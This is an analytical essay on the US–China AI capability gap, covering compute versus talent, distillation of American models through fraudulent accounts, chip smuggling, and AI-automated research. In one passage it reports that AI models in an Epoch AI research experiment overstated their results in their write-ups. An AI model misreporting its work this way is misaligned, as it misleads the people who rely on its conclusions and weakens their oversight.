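Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) concludes that talent probably couldn't make up for a tenfold gap in compute. It grants that scarcity can push a laboratory towards risky ideas that save compute, because a small laboratory loses less from a failed run than a large one does. But the laboratories with the most chips can also pay the most for talent. Junior researchers earn about $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, compared with $100,000–200,000 at DeepSeek. OpenAI and Google also developed most of the field's largest advances,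 such as modern language models and models trained to reason. That record is some evidence for the paper's conclusion, but it comes from years when China had far fewer leading researchers than it has now.

### Why the elasticity is still unknown

Few companies train leading models, and those that do have expanded their staff and compute together. Cunningham and colleagues report that staff at leading laboratories has grown about 2–3 times a year, while the world's supply of AI chips has grown 3.3 times a year. With both rising so quickly, it is hard to tell which produced the progress. A laboratory that doubled its researchers and kept its compute fixed would help separate the two effects, but hardly any company has a reason to do that.

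The companies also keep the necessary figures private. Epoch AI could divide the spending of MiniMax and Z.ai into compute, staff and other costs, but could not separate Anthropic's staff costs from the rest. Whitfill and Wu counted all employees because they had no separate figures for researchers, and estimated many of the wages from job advertisements and salary websites.

The old data may also be a poor guide to laboratories of today's size. OpenAI spent about $5 billion on R&D compute in all of 2024. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure for all purposes in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. If experiments must grow with the models, researchers may now be less able to replace compute than they were when Whitfill and Wu's records began.

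Newer research has not settled the matter. In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, called the earlier estimates inconclusive. They said it was still unclear whether larger training runs require larger experiments. The answer determines whether the estimated elasticity is 2.58 or near zero. A month later, *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) said that experiment compute could be a strong complement to research labour, but left the question to future research.

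Laboratories could find out much more themselves about how far researchers can replace compute. Cunningham and colleagues suggest giving teams random amounts of staff and compute and comparing their progress, though that would be expensive. A cheaper way is to ask research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, with twice the compute, and with twice both.

Asking managers in both countries how much extra researchers would speed up their work would be especially useful. If the elasticity of substitution between researchers and computing power is 1, tripling the researchers raises the pace of research by 73% in both an American laboratory and a Chinese one with a fifth of the chips. If the elasticity is 0.5, it raises the American pace by 50% and the Chinese pace by only 12.5%. If Chinese managers expected far less from extra researchers than American managers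 did, that would be good evidence that a shortage of chips is limiting what China's researchers can achieve.

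## Other explanations for the small gap

China's best models trail American ones by only months despite a severe shortage of chips. Exceptional researchers are one possible explanation, but Chinese laboratories may also be training on answers from American models, using more foreign chips than the usual counts include, and building on methods that other laboratories have published. Any of these could narrow the gap even if Chinese researchers were no better than American ones.

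### What American companies and officials allege

Distillation is a normal technique when a company applies it to its own models. Google, for example, makes its small, cheap Gemini Flash models by distilling larger ones, according to Toner's (2026) *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*. American companies object when competitors distil their models, because this violates the companies' terms of service. Anthropic doesn't sell access to its Claude models in China.

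The accusations grew during 2026. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), published in February, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Defense One (2026) reported that OpenAI told members of Congress the same month that DeepSeek was still trying to distil American models. In July the US government accused Moonshot of distilling an Anthropic model to build Kimi K3 and of using banned Nvidia chips, according to the OECD's *US Accuses China's Moonshot AI of Stealing Anthropic Model* (2026).

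In September the National Security Agency, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA named six Chinese companies and said distillation was the core of their development strategy, "not merely a supplement", according to CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models*. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published the same month, gave much larger numbers than the company had in February.

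| Company | Exchanges with Claude, February report | September report | Period of the September figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | not named | 151 million | May to July |
| Moonshot | 3.4 million | 23 million | May to July |
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 12.1 million | 14 days in July |
| Z.ai | not named | 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July |
| Xiaomi | not named | 400,000 | 20 days in March and April |
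| MiniMax | 13 million | no figure | |

Outsiders can't check these figures, because only Anthropic can see its account records, and it has a commercial interest in the accusation. But other American companies report the same thing. In July, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said it was too early to tell whether Moonshot had trained Kimi K3 on OpenAI's outputs (The Next Web, *OpenAI’s Brockman Says Kimi K3 Is ‘Pretty Good,’ Won’t Confirm Distillation*). On 30 September, OpenAI accused Moonshot of large-scale distillation (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*).

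Anthropic says that Moonshot and DeepSeek, besides using Claude's answers as training data, passed some of their own customers' requests to Claude and returned its answers as if their own models had written them. If so, some people who were impressed by a Chinese model were actually reading Claude's answers. Tests on downloaded weights avoid this problem.

### How China answered

The three companies accused in February had not replied publicly when TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation* appeared. Moonshot replied after the release of Kimi K3. *Kimi K3火了，月之暗面回应争议* (李, 2026) reports that Huang Zhenxin, who runs Moonshot's enterprise business, denied that K3 copied existing models and credited its original design. Moonshot says changes to the model's structure made K3 about 2.5 times as efficient to scale up as K2. Even Dean Ball of OpenAI, who attacked the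 release of K3's weights, accepted that distillation could not explain K3's performance.

According to 华尔街见闻's *白宫高官指控Kimi“偷师”Anthropic，Kimi员工回怼*, another Moonshot employee pointed out that Anthropic's Fable had come out only 15 days before K3, and joked that training a frontier model from it in that time would be a Guinness world record. The timing is a good answer to the claim that K3 depended on Fable, but it doesn't address older American models. The September advisory alleges that Moonshot distilled 18 American models, including Fable.

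China's Commerce Ministry said in July that the accusations lacked evidence and that many American companies distil Chinese models too (translated in CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*). By September the ministry was defending distillation as a common and neutral technique (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*). It still called the allegations groundless, but defending the practice does little to rebut them.

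The ministry is right that American companies also learn from Chinese models. For example, Thinking Machines used data generated by Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 in an early stage of fine-tuning its Inkling model, according to Sequoia's *America's Open-Model Paradox*. However, this was legal because Moonshot publishes K2.5 as an open model, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic prohibit this use of their models.

### How much distillation could save

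Nathan Lambert, who helped build the open model Olmo 3, estimated in *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* (Interconnects) that Moonshot and MiniMax had collected 150–400 billion tokens by February. One stage of Olmo 3's training used 20 billion tokens of similar data, so 150 billion or more could noticeably improve a model. Lambert thought DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges were too few to matter, but Anthropic's later figure for DeepSeek is 80 times as large. If Alibaba's exchanges were as long as Lambert assumed for the others, they contained 1.5–3.8 trillion tokens.

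Epoch AI guesses that distillation can reduce the compute needed for a given ability several-fold. Part of its evidence comes from DeepSeek, which trained smaller Qwen models on R1's answers. A 32-billion-parameter version scored 72.6% on a mathematics competition, compared with R1's 79.8%. It was further behind on difficult science questions, scoring 62.1% to R1's 71.5%. The smallest version, with 1.5 billion parameters, scored only 28.9% on the same mathematics competition. Distillation works well for some skills if the student model is large enough.

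If effective compute grows tenfold a year, a threefold saving equals almost six months of growth. Without distillation, a Chinese model that is now six months behind might be a year behind. This estimate is probably near the upper limit, because Epoch's examples come largely from popular benchmarks and from models smaller than their teachers. A distilled model may do better on those benchmarks than elsewhere.

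Reinforcement learning also limits what distillation can do, because a lab must generate the model's attempts at each problem on its own chips. In *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, Lambert argues that distillation matters less as this stage of training grows. He thinks it is most useful for giving a model a start in an unfamiliar field. Beren (2026), in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be*, also doubts that losing access to the models they distill would slow Chinese labs much. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* predicts a temporary setback that would hurt independent labs more than large technology companies, which have plenty of their own data.

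Anthropic disagrees. It says its own experiments produced significant gains from fewer exchanges than the Chinese companies collected, and that better reasoning carries over to subjects the exchanges barely covered. It hasn't said how many months those gains are worth. In April, the White House took a more modest position than the September advisory, saying in a memo quoted by Asia Times that models distilled without permission "do not replicate the full performance of the original". Toner's judgement seems the most reasonable. Distillation clearly helps, but it probably isn't the main reason Chinese companies can follow so closely.

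### Foreign chips

Chinese companies have obtained foreign chips in several ways, some of them legal. From 2022, American export controls still let Nvidia sell modified chips to China, first the H800 and later the H20. News of restrictions planned for December 2024 leaked that July, and Heim says Chinese firms stockpiled enough high-bandwidth memory, a component of AI chips, to last several years.

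In what may have been the largest single breach of the controls, TSMC made about 3 million chip dies (the pieces of silicon that do the computing) for Huawei through another Chinese company. Heim estimated that these could provide as much computing power as 1 million H100s. That is more than Epoch AI's median estimate of all the computing power smuggled through 2025.

Smuggling still happens on a large scale. According to Anthropic's *2028*, US prosecutors have charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two other people with diverting $2.5 billion of servers to China. If those servers cost about $32,000 per chip, as SemiAnalysis estimated for DeepSeek's, the case involves roughly 78,000 chips, or about 12% of Epoch's median estimate.

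Renting chips is easier, because American export law covers their sale but not their remote use. Anthropic cites a Financial Times report that Alibaba and ByteDance train their main models on restricted chips in Southeast Asian data centres. The House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 in January 2026 to close this loophole, but the Senate had not passed the bill by May.

The US government has also relaxed its rules on chip sales, allowing Nvidia in December 2025 to sell China the H200, a version of the H100 with more memory, according to AI Scroll's *AI Distillation Controversy*. Meanwhile, American officials accuse Chinese companies of smuggling other powerful chips. Chinese companies still bought most of their AI chips from foreign suppliers in 2025. Chinese manufacturers' share of the market is growing, but it was only 41% that year, according to *Testimony of Kyle I. Chan* (2026).

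Ignoring smuggled chips would make China's researchers look better than they are. Chinese companies legally owned about 1 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. Smuggled chips would increase that by about 66% on Epoch's median estimate and 160% on its highest. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, those increases equal about 2.6 and 5 months of growth, respectively. Rented chips would add more compute.

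But Chinese companies still seem to be short of chips. Moonshot stopped accepting new subscribers 48 hours after it released K3, because demand had almost reached the limit of its computing clusters. It may have had enough chips to train K3 but not to serve everyone who wanted it. That fits Heim's view that export controls hurt a whole industry before they stop any one model.

### Published methods and ideas that travel

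A follower also benefits from methods that other laboratories have published. Sometimes it only needs to know that something is possible. Epoch AI notes that a small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release, with limited public information. DeepSeek's R1 is another example. Epoch estimates that R1 took about a tenth as much compute to train as OpenAI's o1, though its figure for o1 is speculative.

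Secret methods spread too, because, as Toner told senators, an important one may be only a few sentences long. Other material, such as training data, is harder for a person to carry but easier for a hacker to steal. In April 2026 hackers took four terabytes of data from Mercor, which supplies training data to American laboratories. Much of it could probably help whoever obtains it to train a model.

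Even a laboratory that understood a new method on the day of its release couldn't match the leader immediately, because it would need time to train a model with it. Epoch gives three months as an example, during which the leader also improves.

Open publication can't explain why China in particular is so close to the United States. Laboratories in France, Japan and Britain can read the same papers, and OpenAI researchers have moved to the French company Mistral. Yet Chinese companies make the best open-weight models. They must have more of something else, which could be chips, money, distilled data or good researchers.

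### What each explanation predicts

If Chinese laboratories mainly copied American models, their own models should do worst on new or unusual tasks, where they have no answers to copy. The longer gap on private tests suggests that they do. Lambert also cites CritPt, a set of research-level physics problems on which American laboratories are far ahead.

However, other causes would produce the same pattern. Lambert thinks Chinese companies focus more on benchmarks because they need good scores to get noticed, which would make public results look better even without distillation. A shortage of chips could also leave a model with narrower knowledge, as DeepSeek said of V3.2.

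Mythos provides a better test, because Anthropic never offered it to the general public and has seen no attempts to distil it. If Chinese laboratories depended on copying, they should have had particular trouble matching it. But less than six months after giving selected users access to Mythos Preview, Anthropic warned that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 had comparable hacking abilities, Ruberry reported. Anthropic also accuses Z.ai of distilling those abilities from another American company's best model, so the match with Mythos is not strong evidence against the importance of distillation.

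If talent is the main cause, Chinese laboratories should invent methods that others adopt. This prediction has held up well. Z.ai uses DeepSeek's sparse attention, and DeepSeek uses a training procedure that Moonshot adapted for large models. Distillation doesn't explain these inventions well, because a model's answers don't reveal how its designers built the network. American companies might have discovered some of the same methods and kept them secret, but DeepSeek could not have learned them from Claude's answers either.

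The popularity of Chinese models in America is weaker evidence. Prominent American developers now build products on them, as Hsiao (2026) reported in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models*. But a start-up may choose a Chinese model because it is cheap and easy to modify, even if it was built with ordinary methods.

If hidden or stockpiled chips keep the capability gap small, the gap should widen as the export controls take effect. It hasn't so far, and the American lead on Arena shrank greatly between 2023 and 2026 even as the United States tightened its controls. But Chinese companies kept finding other sources of chips, and the chips they already had remained useful for years. Epoch AI tentatively guesses that the capability gap has changed little because the overall compute gap has changed little. The controls may never have been tight enough to test the prediction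 properly.

### Whether the causes can be separated

A modest number of uncounted chips can change the conclusion about talent. In the earlier example, a laboratory with a fifth of the leader's chips needed methods about 1.6 times as efficient to stay six months behind. If smuggled and rented chips bring its true share to a third, it can stay six months behind with methods no better than the leader's. To be only three months behind with that share, it needs methods 1.7 times as efficient, an advantage that distillation alone might provide.

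Without good researchers, DeepSeek would have had trouble using either the chips or the distilled data. Lambert says that training on a stronger model's answers sometimes makes the student worse, and that the best teacher is often a smaller model that people wouldn't expect. Finding out which answers help is a research problem. DeepSeek also had to work around the H800's slower connections and imprecise arithmetic. Talent multiplies the value of the other resources, so it makes little sense to assign each cause a percentage of the small gap.

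A laboratory could measure the effect of distillation by training the same model twice, once with data from American models and once without. It would have to filter the data for the second run carefully, because text from ChatGPT and Claude is now widespread on the internet. No company accused of distillation has an obvious reason to publish such a result.

Better American defences against distillation might provide a rougher test. Anthropic strengthened its defences when it released Fable 5 in the summer of 2026. On Raschka's measure, Moonshot's lag at release then fell from about three months for K3 to about two for K3.1 Pro. That is only one model, and Moonshot could still use data it had already collected. If distillation matters most to independent laboratories, effective defences should make Moonshot and Z.ai fall behind ByteDance, which has a great deal of its own video data. If all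 three kept pace with the American companies, distillation would be a much less convincing explanation for the small gap.

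## What happens when AI does the research

Counts of AI talent include only people, but AI systems already write most of the code at some leading laboratories. Several American companies say they are building systems that can do AI research on their own. If they succeed, a laboratory's research workforce will depend mostly on how good its best model is and how many copies its chips can run. China's advantage in people would then matter much less.

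### How chips become researchers

Suppose an American laboratory employs 1,000 researchers and a Chinese one employs 2,000. Their models are equally good, each copy of a model does as much research as one person, and the American laboratory has five times the compute for running copies. If the Chinese laboratory runs 10,000 copies, the American one runs 50,000. Counting people and copies, the American laboratory then has 51,000 researchers and the Chinese one has 12,000. The two workforces would be equal if the Chinese laboratory ran only 250 copies and the American one ran 1,250.

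The same chips also have to run the experiments. A laboratory that is short of chips can hire more people today, but if AI copies do all the research, the shortage reduces the number of researchers as well as experiments. In the earlier equal-weights example, a Chinese laboratory with a fifth of the compute and as many researchers as its American rival improved its methods at 0.45 times the American pace, at an elasticity of substitution of 1. If it also had only a fifth of the researchers, its pace would be 0.2 times the American one at any elasticity. If it could copy nothing from its rival, it would then fall about 4.6 months further behind each year, compared with 3.2 months when people do the research.

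That is probably too pessimistic for China, because copies of one model have the same blind spots and the last 10,000 copies may add little. Pooling chips would also help. If China put two-thirds of its chips into one project, the leading American company would have only about 1.3 to 1.6 times as much compute, and the Chinese pace would be 0.63–0.77 times the American one.

Chinese researchers could also make each copy run more efficiently. AI agents read a lot of code and long records of their own work. DeepSeek's V4 processes very long texts more efficiently, which could let the same chips run almost four times as many copies on such work. But DeepSeek published the method, so American laboratories can use it too.

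Model quality matters as well as the number of copies. *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a small trial by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. METR randomly assigned people to one of two Anthropic models, Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5, and gave them eight hours to make a script for fine-tuning a model run faster. People using Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match what people using Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, so they worked about 1.8 times as fast.

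Anthropic released those two models roughly five months apart, which is similar to many estimates of China's lag. Chinese researchers who had to rely on their own country's models might be at a similar disadvantage on this kind of work. The effect on research as a whole would be smaller, because progress also depends on compute. In July, a researcher writing for METR (2026) guessed that researchers would have to become about 3.5 times as productive for overall progress to double. By the same relationship, researchers who were 1.8 times as productive would make progress about 1.4 times as fast. That difference could set China back about 1.6 months a year if it copied nothing, although one eight-hour task is weak evidence for this estimate.

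### Why judgement could become more valuable

Automation could also make the best human researchers more valuable, as long as people still choose the problems and judge the results. When AI speeds up coding, a laboratory can implement many more ideas than it has chips to test, so the ability to pick promising ideas matters more.

Suppose a project takes an American laboratory ten weeks: four to write the code, four to run the experiments, and two to decide what to try and interpret the results. A Chinese laboratory with a fifth of the chips needs 20 weeks for the same experiments, or 26 weeks in all. If AI cuts the coding to half a week, the project takes 6.5 weeks in America and 22.5 in China. The American laboratory saves 35% of its time and the Chinese one only 13%, because experiments take up most of its time.

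Now suppose a researcher with unusually good taste can get the same answer from half the experiments. This saves the American laboratory another two weeks, or 31% of the remaining time, and the Chinese laboratory ten weeks, or 44%. Before AI took over the coding, the savings would have been 20% and 38%. Automation has made taste more valuable in both laboratories, and taste still saves the most time where chips are scarce.

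This helps China only if it has enough people with that skill, but its lead in numbers shrinks or disappears among more selective groups of researchers. AI is likely to replace routine programming and well-defined experiments first, and much of China's numerical advantage may be in that kind of work.

The nanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, gives some idea of which work AI takes over first. According to *An apple picking model for AI R&D*, AI systems helped with four recent improvements, but people made deeper contributions. One of these deeper contributions, the training procedure Muon, cut the training time by 21% in October 2024, and Moonshot and DeepSeek now use it. The article also describes an AI method that beat the best human version of one chip program by more than 15%. Expert programmers thought its strategy resembled that of the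 best human entries, "but executed better".

Good open-weight models are another reason to doubt that automation must favour America. A Chinese laboratory can adapt a model as strong as Moonshot's K3.1 Pro to its research and run as many copies as its chips allow. But American laboratories can do their research with models they have not released, and Chinese models look weaker on some unpublished tests. American and Chinese models can therefore score similarly on public benchmarks and still differ a lot in how much they contribute to their own laboratories' research.

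### What AI researchers could do in 2026

AI is now very good at research tasks with clear goals. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reports METR's latest tests. METR measures how long each task takes skilled people, then finds the task length at which a model succeeds 50% of the time. That length was about an hour in March 2025. Public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers, and the length is doubling about every 3.6 months. On coding and optimisation tasks, the models usually matched or beat the skilled people METR tested.

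Models did less well on tasks that required judgement. METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff considered none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Laboratories can train a model on code by running the code to see whether it works, but it may take months to learn whether a research direction was a good choice. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found faster progress on three measures concentrated in programming and mathematics, and warned that it might not extend to work that is harder to check. Still, METR found that models were improving on its hard-to-score tasks too.

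Inventing a new method takes both engineering and judgement. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an Epoch AI experiment that tested whether AI models could do it. Epoch chose a recent human invention that the models had never seen, a way of training a model to teach itself from its previous mistakes. It asked the models to find their own method that improved performance as much, and let them run experiments costing thousands of dollars in chip time.

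OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both models' write-ups overstated their results. Two newer models did better but still fell short, even though they already had information about the human method. The experiment covered only one invention, so it can't show how often AI would succeed elsewhere, but it supports the view that research taste was still scarce in 2026. The overstatements also matter because a laboratory that can't trust its AI researchers' conclusions needs people who can check them.

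### Whether whole laboratories are moving faster

AI can help a laboratory a lot without making its progress much faster. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that its engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did in 2021–2025. Some of that code may be longer than a person would have written, and some may be code nobody would have bothered to write before. METR's July note suggested that such code might be worth only 5–20% as much as ordinary code.

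*My picture of the present in AI*, written earlier in 2026, estimated that AI made engineering 1.6 times as fast but overall progress only 1.15 to 1.2 times as fast. The overall gain is smaller because engineering is only part of the research work, experiments still take compute, and better methods are only one source of progress.

By November, METR thought the overall effect at Anthropic was much larger. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR staff examined internal data on training, computing and unreleased models, and interviewed employees. They estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. As Mowshowitz summarised in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), they attributed most of the increase to AI and saw no bottleneck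 that would prevent further acceleration.

If AI caused more than half of that doubling, AI alone made progress about one and a half times as fast. In the scenario *AI 2027*, a speed-up of that size keeps OpenBrain ahead of a merged Chinese laboratory. Mowshowitz judged that the full twofold speed-up put Anthropic several months ahead of the scenario's timeline.

Outsiders can't check much of this. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to protect information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR also said much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. The redactions suggest that Anthropic thinks competitors could benefit from knowing how it works. If so, some of the methods behind its speed may spread as other secrets do, although a Chinese laboratory would still need enough chips to use what it learned.

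By contrast, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) found no significant speed-up of the company's AI research and development as a whole. AI wrote most of the company's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. The company's internal measure of capability had risen at a steady rate, and it attributed Argon's unusually high score to more compute and organisational investment.

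A month later, its chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors, a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, 2026). Google had just released four versions of Gemini 4 in five weeks. Faisal (2026), in *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself*, noted that Kavukcuoglu did not claim the process ran without people. Kavukcuoglu said people would keep overseeing it.

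Both accounts may be true. If each improvement is harder to find than the last, AI could do a lot of useful work just to keep progress steady. The laboratory's practices may also have changed between the report and the interview. Still, the October report is better evidence than the interview, because it gives measurements and an executive has reasons to make a run of new products sound impressive. Google and Anthropic may also be getting different amounts of help from AI.

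METR's estimate also provides some evidence on whether research labour can make up for compute. Davidson (2026) argues in *Updates from METR report* that Anthropic's progress roughly doubled in speed when its research labour grew faster, even though its compute growth did not accelerate. This counts against the view that extra researchers achieve almost nothing without extra chips, though Davidson still thinks compute could become a bottleneck later.

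That is mildly encouraging for China, since extra human researchers should help for the same reason extra AI researchers do. But Anthropic started with far more compute than most Chinese laboratories have, and a team that can run few experiments would reach the limit sooner.

### AI research inside China

Chinese teams are also trying to automate AI research. In August 2026, the company 衔远科技 and Tsinghua University released an open 35-billion-parameter model for this purpose, according to 机器之心's *谷歌Jeff Dean离职创业押注AI自动研究，清华系团队开源35B AI4AI模型* (2026). A fourth-year undergraduate and a third-year doctoral student at Tsinghua led the project, an example of young researchers trained in China doing advanced work.

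机器之心's *最强AI改进自己仅得0.16分?* (2026) covers a new test of whether coding agents can design better AI, on which the strongest model scored only 0.16. The article distinguishes designing better AI from making existing systems run more efficiently, where the hardware eventually limits the gains. Chinese laboratories have been especially good at efficiency, and AI agents may soon be able to do much of that work too.

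Neither example shows how much AI speeds up research at DeepSeek, Moonshot or Alibaba. DeepSeek and ByteDance have hired people to work on agents and could use the results in their own research, but that doesn't show a speed-up like the one METR estimated at Anthropic.

The speed-up in China matters a great deal for the capability gap. Suppose a Chinese laboratory is six months behind when AI doubles the American pace of progress, and that neither side copies the other from then on. The lag then depends on how much AI speeds up the Chinese laboratory:

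| Chinese pace compared with before | Lag after one year | Lag after two years |
|---|---|---|
| No faster | 9 months | 15 months |
| 1.5 times as fast | 6 months | 9 months |
| Twice as fast | 3 months | 3 months |

In the last row, the difference in ability is the same as at the start, but the lag falls to three months because the American laboratory now makes that much progress in half the time. In the middle row, the lag looks stable for a year even though the Chinese laboratory is falling further behind in ability. A steady lag in 2027 would therefore be poor evidence that Chinese researchers were keeping up.

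### How long a talent advantage could last

China's researchers would need years to close the gap. In the most favourable case calculated earlier, a pooled Chinese project has up to four times as much talent as the United States, and its methods improve about 50% faster. If American laboratories didn't copy those methods, the project would gain about 2.9 months a year and need about two years to close a six-month lag. If its methods improved only 10% faster, it would need more than ten years.

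The time available depends on when AI can do the whole research process, including choosing problems. Mowshowitz cites an extrapolation from Anthropic's internal data in which Claude leads the company's research by mid-2027 and could do nearly all of it by the end of that year. The AI Futures Project's slower estimate ran from mid-2028 to mid-2030. According to *RSI Is the New AGI*, Anthropic itself thinks the most likely outcome is that AI-aided engineering keeps accelerating while people stay in control of research.

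If AI takes over the research by the end of 2027, China would gain only about three months of progress before then, even in the most favourable case. After that, the number of Chinese graduates would hardly matter, and the advantage would go to whoever had the best model and the most chips to run it. A smaller lag would still help China then, because its first AI systems doing research would be closer in quality to America's. But organising a merger of Chinese laboratories could take most of the remaining time, and students starting university now would enter the field far too late.

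China's talent would have years to affect the capability gap if models kept improving at coding but stayed poor at choosing problems and judging results. Chinese laboratories would also need enough chips to test their researchers' best ideas, and open-weight models good enough that American researchers didn't get much more help from AI than Chinese researchers did. A student who starts a doctorate in 2026 could join a laboratory around 2031, about when the AI Futures Project thought China might begin making large numbers of its own advanced chips.
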